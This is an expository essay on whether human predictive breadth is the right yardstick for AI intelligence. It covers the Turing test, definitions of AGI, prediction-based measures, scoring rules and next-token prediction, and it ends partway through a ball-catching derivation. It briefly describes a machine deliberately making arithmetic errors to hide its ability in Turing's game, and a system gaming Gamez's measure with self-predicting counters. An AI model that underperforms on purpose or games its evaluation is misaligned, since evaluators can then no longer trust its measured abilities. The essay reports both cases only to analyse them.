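# The breadth of human predictive abilities as a yardstick for intelligence

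## The claim and the terms it uses

Some researchers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat the breadth of human predictive abilities as a yardstick for machines. By that yardstick, a program that excels at one kind of prediction has only a small part of what people have. For example, a fielder runs to where a ball is about to come down. An office worker realises that a colleague still expects the meeting on Tuesday, because the colleague missed the email that moved it. A mathematician suspects that a conjecture is true and proves it months later. These tasks draw on very different skills, but they all seem to involve anticipation, because each person reaches an answer about something they have not yet observed or established.

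The argument for the yardstick runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is largely the ability to predict.
2. People predict well across an unusually large number of unrelated domains.
3. The widest competence we know of is the best available standard for intelligence.
4. Researchers should therefore measure machines against the human range, i.e. the spread of performance across people and across the tasks people can do.

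No single author sets out all four steps. They are reconstructed from the work of several people, most of whom hold only some of them.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a recent, plain statement of the idea that intelligence is largely prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, much as one might define an engine as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion, whatever its parts. They divide that work into prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that bring about some outcomes rather than others. Premise 1 gives prediction the larger share, so it claims more than they do. Good steering needs forecasts of where each action would lead, which is some reason to give prediction the larger share. But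 prediction also depends on steering. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a physicist who wants better predictions has to steer by designing and building an experiment, and perhaps by changing course on finding that the apparatus needs stronger magnets.

The usual evidence for human breadth is a comparison with other animals. The article *general intelligence*, on the discussion site LessWrong, compares a bee, born able to build hives, and a beaver, born with an instinct for dams, with a human who looks at both and imagines a huge dam with a honeycomb inside it. A second page of the supplement, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, observes that people in vehicles of their own design fly faster than a peregrine falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale, although natural selection never prepared our ancestors for either. These examples show a range of achievement, and treating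 them as evidence of a range of prediction requires the further, plausible assumption that designing a submarine is largely a matter of predicting what steel and water will do. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that human ability is not universal and that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go much further and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way.

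The argument depends most on premise 3, which its supporters tend to assert only briefly. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, say it is clear that human capabilities are "a key reference point". Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject the standard, report that its defenders justify it on the grounds that human generality is the only example of generality we have. The Foresight Institute's blog post *AI: how close are we?* comes closest to stating the whole claim in one sentence. It offers the range of things humans can do, done as flexibly as humans do them and learned as humans learn them, as a definition of intelligence about as reasonable as any other. That recommendation is modest, and probably should be, because the premise depends on what we happen to have met so far. If a machine were one day competent across more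 domains than people are, the same premise would make the machine the standard.

One can also accept the human standard without the premise about prediction. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties that matter for general intelligence, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, but none is called prediction.

### The basic terms

"Prediction" here means any state of a system that anticipates something not yet observed or established, whether or not anyone puts it into words. A person who glances towards a window expecting a blue or grey sky, and would be startled by a black one, has made a prediction. The thing predicted does not have to lie in the future. A mathematician who expects a conjecture to be true is making a prediction, even though the conjecture is already true or false and the mathematician just doesn't know which. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that one objective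 rule can score all such predictions, a claim that belongs to the formal study of prediction.

A task is a particular piece of work whose result someone can score, such as catching this ball or proving this lemma. An ability is what an observer infers from success on many tasks. Burnell and colleagues warn that quirks in a test's structure can inflate or depress scores for both people and machines, and they recommend testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats. A high score on one multiple-choice test is evidence of reasoning ability, but it may also reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

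Breadth is how many different kinds of task a system can do, and depth is how well it does any one of them. Morris and colleagues (2023) rate systems on both in *Position: Levels of AGI*, calling them generality and performance. Deep Blue, the chess computer, had great depth but almost no breadth, as it could not play checkers. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, had more breadth. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a variant of them broke records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games, though it could not have fetched milk from a shop. Measuring breadth requires deciding whether tasks such as Go and chess are two kinds or one, and the result depends on that decision.

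The breadth of a system's abilities also depends on whether one counts what it can do now or what it can learn to do. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to ask about learning, and illustrate the difference with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, and a test confined to them would rank her first. But Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour, and perhaps lay out streets for another town.

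A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare systems. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the machine. Burnell and colleagues add that the people should work under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The choice of group matters because a machine that beats a random passer-by may still lose to a specialist.

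Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The term's earliest known use included the comparison with people. Another early definition then omitted it, but it has since returned.

### Where the human standard came from

Alan Turing gave the comparison its first famous form in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room sends typed questions to a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper he restates the game with a machine and a man as the two players, which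 is closer to the Turing test as most people now know it.

Turing designed the imitation game to test a broad range of abilities. He noted that questions and answers can introduce almost any field of human endeavour, and his examples include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. He also addressed the objection that a machine could never have as much diversity of behaviour as a man, replying that this only meant machines had too little storage. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of around 10⁹ would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

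The game tests depth less well. In the specimen exchange, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and then gets the sum wrong by exactly 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since great accuracy would give it away. So the game rewards a machine for hiding whatever it does better than people. It also leaves out bodily skill, because Turing wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations. Of the three opening examples, the colleague's mistaken belief and the theorem could both come up over a teleprinter, but the ball could come up only as a topic of conversation. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) lists critics' standing complaints that the test is too behavioural, too oriented to language,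 too symbolic and not grounded in the physical world.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is about the arms race that might follow if molecular manufacturing and advanced AI automated military production. As Burnell and colleagues quote him, Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The last condition suits a paper on military power, where whether a machine could take a person's place matters more than whether it resembles one.

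Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, arrived at the same words independently. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001, while Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, and Legg suggested the replacement in reply to an email. Goertzel liked its echo of *g*, the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. He was less happy with "general", because he thought every real system solves some kinds of problem better than others. The definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from the book requires self-understanding, self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve new ones, but does not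 mention human beings.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the central passage, which says that AI programs must be able to perform the jobs humans ordinarily perform, and that the fraction of jobs they can do would measure progress. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that Nilsson relaxed the condition later in the same proposal. Programs need only have the potential to automate the jobs completely, whether or not any employer has actually automated them. Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, place the two tests side by side and list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

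This list avoids two faults in Turing's game. It includes jobs such as roofer's helper, which need bodily skill that can't be tested by teleprinter, and jobs such as financial examiner, which give a machine no reason to fake mistakes in arithmetic. But because the test takes its tasks from the labour market, it counts an ability only as far as somebody pays for it, and people aren't paid for much of what they predict every day, such as how a friend will take bad news. The economist Brynjolfsson (2022) objects on other grounds. He quotes Nilsson's claim that human-level AI would imply the automation of most paid tasks, and warns against making human-like machines the goal, since people without power could end up with no means of improving their position. He calls this the Turing Trap.

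The companies that build AI have mostly kept the human comparison. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare several of their definitions. OpenAI writes of systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a standard close to Nilsson's, while Google asks for AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer then hires it without knowing it is a machine. He would call AI transformative once it could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Fletcher and Khan observe that the company definitions do not specify which humans to compare against. The phrase "as capable as humans" could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average, and a machine might meet one of these conditions years before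 another.

### Matching people and being intelligent

Whether a machine matches people is a different question from whether it is intelligent, and Turing distinguished the two. He raised the objection to his own game that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play the game well. Passing the test therefore counts as some evidence of intelligence, but failing it leaves the question open. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would be found out at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and hardly anyone would conclude from this that the man cannot think.

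On Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, a thing can do the work of intelligence while having very little in common with a person. Their examples are the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices across a huge range of companies better than any individual does, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers a chessboard towards checkmate. Both work only in narrow domains. The LessWrong article, in a passage on artificial general intelligence, argues that when minds differ greatly in design, we do not know whether being able to work on a very wide variety of problems has to go together with roughly human levels of success. A machine could perhaps handle as many kinds of problem as people do and be better or worse at nearly all of them.

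Fletcher and Khan point to software that beats people but that nobody calls AGI. Google's search engine has outdone every individual at recalling facts for at least a decade, and Excel solves complex financial equations instantly. A defender of the human standard can fairly reply that each of these programs matches people on one task, while the standard requires many. But the standard then depends on which tasks are included, which the phrase "human level" doesn't specify.

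The two questions would be easier to merge if all intelligent beings could be ranked on a single scale, with people at a known point. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) calls this view the linear model and finds that discussions of AI progress often assume it. Without such a scale, a machine can be far above people in some respects and far below them in others, so there is no single answer to whether it has reached human intelligence.

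Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025 and that the event barely made the news. The article grants that machines now equal or surpass people in many areas, but it finds something still missing and mentions the complexity of being an embodied human. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a *Nature* comment reposted by Conffab, takes Turing to have been asking whether machines could display the flexible, general competence characteristic of human thought, and concludes that the answer now looks like "yes". Neither piece disputes that the machine passed, but they differ over what intelligence requires beyond passing, so another round of the imitation game would not settle their disagreement.

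## Intelligence defined as the ability to predict

Writers who tie intelligence to prediction disagree about how much of intelligence prediction accounts for. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Gamez, in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), calls prediction the most important component of intelligence, and infers that we can measure a system's intelligence if we can accurately measure its ability to predict. Agüera y Arcas, in *What is Intelligence?* (2025), makes the strongest claim, that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. Chen, in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), thinks intelligence also requires the ability to benefit from prediction.

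Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, bases his argument on his experience with LaMDA, a language model that the company trained on a huge body of internet text to predict the next word. By 2021 LaMDA could pass several aptitude tests and hold an interesting, though imperfect, conversation, which by his account nobody had expected of a next-word predictor. He asks whether intelligence is a side effect of solving prediction or equivalent to it, and his book defends equivalence. His position is close to functionalism, the view that a thing is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, a carbon nanotube device that does everything a kidney does is a kidney. Similarly, he sees no scientific basis for saying that a machine that passes every test of intelligence isn't really intelligent.

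LaMDA fits the side-effect view about as well. It is evidence that training a system to predict can make it good at other things, but that would also happen if intelligence were a by-product. Functionalism doesn't settle the question either, because a functionalist can hold that intelligence involves more than predicting. If intelligence and the ability to predict were equivalent, anything intelligent would predict well and anything that predicts well would be intelligent. The first claim is plausible, but the second is much harder to believe.

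Gamez makes the weaker claim and argues for it from an extreme case. An agent with perfect predictive ability would know what would happen under every possible arrangement of its surroundings, so it could plan the sequence of actions most likely to achieve its goals. Prediction is therefore very useful to an agent that already has goals and can act on them, but it doesn't give the agent any goals.

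Chen gives the example of a student who allows thirty minutes to walk to school and finds after twenty that he is only halfway. Prediction explains how the student knows he will be late, but not why he starts to run. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability". It consists of thinking up actions that are open to the agent and assigning a value to the states they lead to.

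Chen also distinguishes spontaneous from reactive prediction. Spontaneous prediction, such as forming a conjecture, needs no outside trigger, runs over longer periods and involves revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Reactive prediction is a quick response to a stimulus, such as jumping clear of a truck, and relies on recognising a pattern. Measuring even this single ability therefore takes more than one kind of test. Chen would test spontaneous prediction with plenty of time and little stress, and reactive prediction with one quick attempt.

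### How to score a prediction

Prediction is an attractive measure partly because there is a good way to score it. The simplest rule, however, rewards overclaiming. Under this linear rule, a machine's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. Suppose the machine has to say how likely it is that the sky is blue, and the true chance is 0.8. If it honestly reports 0.8, it scores 0.8 on eight days in ten and 0.2 on the other two, so its average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it claims to be certain that the sky is blue, it scores 1 on eight days in ten and 0 on the other two, which averages 0.80. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example but give 0.64 for the honest report, because they leave out the 0.04 contributed by the days when the sky isn't blue. The correction doesn't affect their conclusion.

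The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the machine gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, the logarithm of 1, because smaller probabilities have negative logarithms. With natural logarithms, the honest report of 0.8 averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A machine that reports 0.99 scores slightly better on the blue days, but on the other days it gave the actual outcome a probability of only 0.01 and scores −4.61, which lowers its average to −0.93.

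| Reported chance of blue | Average linear score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.80 (the true chance) | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | minus infinity |

For any true chance p, a machine that reports r gets an average log score of p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this expression is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r equals p, so the machine does best by reporting what it believes.

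Some other scoring rules also give forecasters their best expected score for reporting their true beliefs, including the Brier score, which penalises the square of the error. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because, they say, it is the only rule that gives the same total however a question is divided. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to a blue sky and 0.9 to dry ground if the sky is blue, and both turn out to be true. Scored as two questions, the forecasts get ln 0.8 = −0.22 and ln 0.9 = −0.11, which add up to −0.33. Scored as one question, "blue and dry" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and ln 0.72 is also −0.33.

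In principle, one could use the log score to add up results from a person's predictions about the weather, a ball and a colleague on a single scale. To include predictions made without words, a researcher would first have to work out what probabilities a fielder's movements express. But the log score doesn't determine which questions to ask or how many of each kind, so whoever writes the test decides what counts as breadth. A test with a thousand questions about the weather and one about a colleague would mostly measure knowledge of the weather.

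### Why steering is harder to score

Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because good predictors with the same information tend to agree, while good steerers often don't. Two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may make the same predictions about the weather and terrain and still try to bring about opposite results. They can check their predictions against reality, but no neutral fact determines which of them should win. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination, the outcome a steerer aims for, a free parameter.

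They support the division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem. Roughly, as they put it, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as if it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which ranks outcomes and fixes how much of one is worth giving up for another. One can check the beliefs against the world, whereas the utility function could be almost anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and Leonard Savage later derived beliefs and utilities together, but the division is the same.

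Aesop's fox illustrates the inefficiency. He jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides they were sour. Suppose a rabbit who can jump higher then offers to fetch them for a small price, and the fox refuses. Either he wanted the grapes and is now passing up a bargain, or he never wanted them and wasted energy jumping. He has let his failure to steer distort his prediction of how the grapes taste.

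A tester can score prediction without choosing a goal, unlike steering, which is a good reason to measure prediction first. This does not suggest that prediction makes up most of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that some steering skills are useful whatever the destination, as driving lessons are. A tester can therefore measure steering by giving everyone the same destination and scoring how well they reach it, as a chess tournament does.

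### Whether the brain is a prediction machine

Neuroscience might seem to offer premise 1 stronger support. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) starts its account of intelligence from predictive processing, a theory of the brain. According to this theory, the brain contains a layered model of the world. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, which sends back only the error, the difference between predicted and actual activity. This saves work because a signal that arrives as expected needs no further processing. Higher layers predict larger things that change more slowly than those predicted by lower layers. The brain can reduce its errors by revising the model or by acting to make the world match the prediction.

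Gamez draws on this theory but says there is "little evidence" for it. He still thinks it fits subjective experience and much of what we know about the brain. For example, it would explain why more connections run down from higher layers than up to them.

The evidence is better for the more modest claim that brains make predictions. Chen mentions mismatch negativity, an electrical response the brain produces when, for example, a sound breaks an established pattern. Poth and colleagues describe experiments in which an animal learns a Y-shaped maze and then begins to pause at the fork. While it pauses, cells in its hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, fire as though it were already running down one of the arms. A brain that did many other things besides predicting could produce both results, so they give little support to the much larger claim that the whole brain's purpose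 is to reduce prediction error.

Poth and colleagues report that it remains controversial whether predictive processing gives a unified explanation of how mind and brain work. They distinguish it from the free-energy principle, a broader proposal that all living things stay alive by minimising free energy, which is roughly the mismatch between an organism's internal model and its surroundings. Some researchers treat predictive processing as one way of carrying out the free-energy principle, but others deny any simple logical equivalence between free energy and prediction error.

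Poth and colleagues understand biological intelligence as accurate prediction, but even they write that "prediction is not everything to adaptive behaviour". An animal also has to apply what it has learned to new situations and adapt it to their details. Their example is the New Caledonian crow, which will bend a wire into a hook when it has no ready-made tool. The crow has apparently recognised that getting food out of a strange apparatus is the same problem as getting grubs out of a tree. On this account, an intelligent animal needs some breadth as well as accuracy.

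Premise 1 could still hold if predictive processing turned out to be false. Someone who defines intelligence by what it does can measure how well a brain predicts without knowing how the brain does it. But that person can't then cite the theory as proof that prediction is most of what intelligence does.

### Gamez's measure of predictive intelligence

Gamez has turned the premise into a formula meant for people, animals and machines. He first asks what an agent should have to predict. In the same room, a person sees colours, a dog maps smells and a small robot with ultrasonic sensors registers distances. It would be unfair to judge the person on predicting smells or the dog on predicting colours it can't see. Gamez therefore scores each agent on how well it predicts its own future internal states, such as its sensor readings.

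He compares the predicted probabilities with the actual ones by means of the Hellinger distance. For a prediction P with probabilities pᵢ and an actual distribution Q with probabilities qᵢ, it is

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √[Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²].

The distance H is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, so 1 − H measures how well they match. Suppose an agent predicts that a sensor will read "wall" with probability 0.8 and "empty" with probability 0.2, when the true probability of each is 0.5. The square roots of the predicted probabilities are 0.894 and 0.447, and the square root of each true probability is 0.707. The squared differences between these square roots add up to about 0.103, which gives a distance of about 0.23 and a match of about 0.77.

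A score of 0.77 is high for a poor prediction. By symmetry, an agent that knew nothing and answered 0.5/0.5 would also score 0.77 if the true chances were 0.8 and 0.2. Gamez acknowledges that random guessing earns some points, as in a multiple-choice test, and suggests subtracting the score of a random guess. His method also needs more information than the log score, which a tester can calculate from one forecast and one outcome. To calculate the Hellinger distance, the tester has to know the actual probabilities.

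Gamez adds up the matches over all the agent's internal states, all the times it makes predictions about and all the situations it can tell apart. He then has to adjust for some surroundings being much easier to predict than others. An agent in front of a lamp that never goes out can always be right by predicting "on". Ideally, Gamez would weight the total by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A million repetitions of "on" have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas the shortest program that prints a million random digits is unlikely to be much shorter than the digits themselves.

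Kolmogorov complexity is connected to prediction because better prediction allows better compression. A good code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so likely outcomes get short codes. In the sky example, the honest forecaster could record the colour in an average of 0.72 bits a day, compared with 1 bit for someone who thought blue and not-blue equally likely. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so Gamez instead uses the compressed length of the agent's predictions divided by their original length. If 1,000 characters of predictions shrink to 20, he multiplies the total match by 0.02.

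Gamez also corrects for breadth, so that an agent that can predict one maze doesn't get double credit for predicting an almost identical one. He adds the scores from all the environments and multiplies the sum by the complexity of the environments described together, divided by the sum of their separate complexities. Suppose an agent scores 10 in each of two mazes, and each maze takes 100 units to describe. If the mazes are nearly identical, a joint description might take 102 units. The agent's total is then 20 × 102/200 = 10.2, barely more than its score for one maze. If the environments have nothing in common, the joint description takes about 200 units and the total stays at about 20.

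This is a promising way to decide whether Go and chess are two kinds of task or one, since it allows for degrees in between. But the formula applies the same factor to every score, which can produce odd results. For example, suppose nine nearly identical mazes and one card game each have a description of 100 units, and all ten together compress to about 200 units. The factor is then 200/1,000 = 0.2. An agent that scores 10 in every maze and nothing at cards gets 0.2 × 90 = 18. An agent that scores 10 at cards and nothing in the mazes gets 2, although it too has mastered one kind of environment. The correction reduces the credit for duplicates, but the ranking still depends on which environments the tester happened to include.

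Gamez calls the resulting total "crystallised intelligence", after the psychologists' term for stored ability, and its rate of change "fluid intelligence". In psychology, fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Gamez's version falls to zero once an agent has learned everything it can from its surroundings, even if the agent would learn just as fast somewhere new. To find out whether it would, one has to move the agent, much as one has to send Alice and Beth to a new part of town to see what Beth gained from the map.

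Gamez tested the measure on a simulated agent in mazes made of walls, empty squares and rewards. The agent could sense the square it stood on and the squares ahead, to its left and to its right. It could turn or jump forward, but jumps into walls failed. Before each move it predicted what its sensors would read afterwards, and where it had no relevant experience it gave every reading equal probability. To find the actual probabilities, Gamez's program switched off the agent's learning and made it try every move in every location. The program then switched learning back on and calculated the agent's crystallised and fluid intelligence as it explored.

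The experiment showed that the calculation is practical for a small system, but there was no independent ranking to check whether the result measures intelligence. IQ tests have some support of this kind because their scores correlate with education and careers. Trying every move in every location would also be impossible for a person in a city.

Gamez (2025), in *P*, presents a later version that scores an agent as it interacts with its normal environment. This version accounts for the complexity of both the agent's predictions and the environment as the agent perceives it. The paper adds an experiment with an agent that predicts time-series data (values recorded over time). The aim is a ratio scale for humans, animals and AI systems, on which one system could meaningfully be called twice as intelligent as another. Both experiments used artificial agents, so comparing species remains a goal.

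### Some awkward cases

A tide table predicts the time of high water months in advance, and it does so better than nearly anyone who lives by the sea. Hardly anybody would call it intelligent. Chen makes the same objection with weather-forecasting systems, which would count as intelligent if predicting were enough. Someone who accepts the equivalence of prediction and intelligence could say that the credit belongs to the people and the computers that worked out the table. That is sensible, but it means that intelligence is the ability to produce good predictions, and that merely containing them isn't enough. (A table that covered every possible question would raise a harder problem, about whether the right behaviour is enough for a mind.)

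The measure Gamez proposed in 2021 would probably give a tide table a low score, if we treat its entries as an agent's predictions. The table covers one narrow environment and never learns. Its Kolmogorov complexity is also low, because a short program that adds up a few dozen regular cycles can generate the tides for years ahead. But an ordinary compression program, the practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, looks for repeated strings. It might miss those cycles and treat the table as fairly complex, which could make the score much too high.

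Yudkowsky and Soares count the stock market as intelligent within its narrow domain. They explain that its prices are accurate because people can get rich by correcting them. If traders expect good news in tomorrow's earnings report, they buy today and the price rises today. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years from an investment in Bank of America, but he predicted better than the market on only one company. It is less clear whether the market is intelligent on the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. Traders benefit from accurate prices, but it's hard to see what the market itself gains from them, or what it would mean for the market to value one outcome over another.

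Gamez describes two agents who want to move a heavy rock fifty metres for a large reward. They devise the same plan, but only one of them is strong enough to carry it out. A measure that adds up rewards, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does, would rate the strong agent as more intelligent, and Gamez reasonably thinks this is wrong. A measure of prediction can rate the two equally. This is harder under the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, because the strong agent benefits from its predictions and has more actions open to it. Chen could reply that only thinking of actions and valuing their results counts, but then receiving the benefit can't be part of intelligence, even though the wording of the definition suggests it is.

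Although Gamez's own measure does not reward strength, it does reward good senses. He accepts that systems with more sensors will score higher, because unseen events disturb their predictions less often. A person or a dog can follow a ball as it bounces around a room, but the small robot only detects an object that comes and goes, which is very hard to predict. The measure could rank two equally clever agents differently if one were short-sighted, much as a measure of rewards does with the strong agent and the weak one.

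Gamez himself raises the most damaging problem for his formula. A system could create a large number of internal counters, increase each by one at every step and predict their values perfectly. The allowance for complexity would make each counter worth very little, but the system could have any number of them and would carry them into every environment, so its total could still be large. Gamez had criticised reward-based measures because a machine could increase its own reward variable, and his measure has a similar weakness. He suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little statistical connection with the environment. This might well work, but the tester would have to decide which features of the environment to check for connections, and Gamez warns that the number of combinations could explode.

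### Whether the definition leaves out goals

The counters illustrate a more general objection, that accurate prediction is worth little unless it is about something that matters. An organism that wanted only to avoid prediction errors could shut itself in a dark, silent room, where it would seldom be surprised. Critics of predictive processing call this the dark-room problem. Defenders usually reply that a living thing expects to be warm and fed, so hunger in the dark room is a kind of prediction error.

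Gamez regards the absence of goals from this definition as an advantage. He observes that people find drinking beer and watching Netflix very rewarding, but that success at either has little to do with IQ. A machine can also adopt goals that take no intelligence to achieve. If its environment switches at random between 0 and 1, it can adopt every possible sequence of the next thousand values as a goal, and it will achieve one of them by doing nothing. These are good reasons to be careful about which goals a test rewards. But the designers of a prediction test must also choose which predictions to reward, and without some view of what is worth knowing, they have no reason to prefer questions about a colleague to questions about a counter.

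Chen adds the missing element to the definition, which makes it less objective. Whether an animal acts intelligently when it licks a wound now depends on whether the observer thinks licking heals wounds or infects them. Chen accepts this and argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence is partly subjective anyway. A more serious difficulty is that Chen also says a person who thinks of many possible actions may be highly intelligent even if their predictions are poor. If so, accurate prediction isn't necessary for intelligence, and the Extended Predictive Hypothesis departs further from premise 1 than one would expect from its name.

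Yudkowsky and Soares count steering as a separate part of intelligence. This is the simplest and most convincing answer, though it gives up the idea that intelligence is only prediction.

### Whether "prediction" has come to mean too much

Defenders answer the dark-room problem by treating a need as an expectation. Critics can fairly suspect that this would let anything count as a prediction. Poth and colleagues describe a heating controller that compares a room's temperature with the desired temperature, and say that one can interpret the desired temperature as a prediction. Chen, setting out the case for the predictive view, treats a comedian who wants to slip at the perfect moment as trying to match his own prediction of that moment. Chen also quotes Gamez's argument that intelligence tests are largely tests of prediction, since many require people to continue a series of numbers or shapes.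 But the missing shape in a puzzle is already settled, and one could just as well say that the person is reasoning about a pattern.

The broad sense of "prediction" covers the puzzle as well as the mathematician's conjecture, and a tester can check whether the answer is right. The heating controller is different. If the room is at 15 degrees and the controller is set to 21, the setting is exactly what the owner wants as a goal, but it is badly wrong as a forecast of the present temperature, and a log score would penalise it heavily. A defender can therefore limit what counts as a prediction by asking whether being wrong about the world would be a fault in the state itself. By this test, the comedian's picture of the perfect moment is a goal, while his belief about when the audience will laugh is a prediction.

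In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) accepts that prediction, reward and intelligence are closely linked in everyday human and animal life, and that smarter people tend to predict better. But he questions whether mathematical theories of intelligence should extend this link far beyond such life. The close relationship we see in people may depend on how people live, in which case it can't show that every possible intelligence consists mostly of prediction. This matters for the yardstick because it is meant to measure machines that may be very unlike us.

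### Guessing the next token

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) compared people with several models at this task, using ordinary web text. One part of the experiment measured how often the first guess was right. The other estimated perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average log score. A perplexity of 20 means that the guesser was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

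People can't state a probability for each of about fifty thousand possible tokens, so the researchers showed them two candidates, asked how likely each was to be the real one, and estimated their perplexity from the answers. People did consistently worse on both measures than even relatively small models, including Ada, one of the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

Researchers at the time generally considered language models worse than people at answering questions and writing code. Ada could beat people at guessing tokens, but nobody thought it was more intelligent than they were. This is still a problem for the view that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. The comparison did put people at a disadvantage, because the models had trained on enormous amounts of text for this exact task, which people rarely practise. Readers also tend to anticipate the meaning of a sentence more than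 its exact wording, and they get no credit for expecting the right idea in different words.

A defender of the equivalence can reply that next-token prediction includes many kinds of prediction. Predicting the last line of a proof requires some mathematics, and predicting what a character in a novel says next requires some knowledge of people, so a perfect predictor of tokens would have to be good at a great many things. That may be true, but Ada was far from perfect. Most tokens in ordinary text depend on grammar, spelling and common phrases, and only a few depend on finishing a proof. Because log scores are summed over tokens, a model can build a large lead on the common tokens and keep it while failing badly on the rare ones. To find out whether it can predict the end of a proof, a tester has to score the proofs separately.

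## Catching a ball: predicting the flight or steering by eye

The fielder in the opening example states no probabilities, and it isn't obvious that she has any. She may work out from the first part of the flight where the ball will land, then run there. Or she may follow a visual rule that brings her to the ball without her ever knowing where it will land. Psychologists have argued over these two accounts for decades. If the second is right, catching a ball may involve very little prediction, even though it is one of the most natural examples of prediction without words.

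### Chapman's rule

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out what a fielder sees when a ball comes straight towards her. Suppose the ball leaves the bat with upward speed u and horizontal speed v, and ignore air resistance. After t seconds its height above her eyes is ut − gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². (For simplicity, the ball starts at eye height.) It returns to eye height after T = 2u/g seconds, so u = gT/2 and the height can also be written as gt(T − t)/2. If she is standing at the landing point, the ball is still a horizontal distance v(T − t) away. The tangent of its elevation angle α is the height divided by that distance:

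tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] / [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v).

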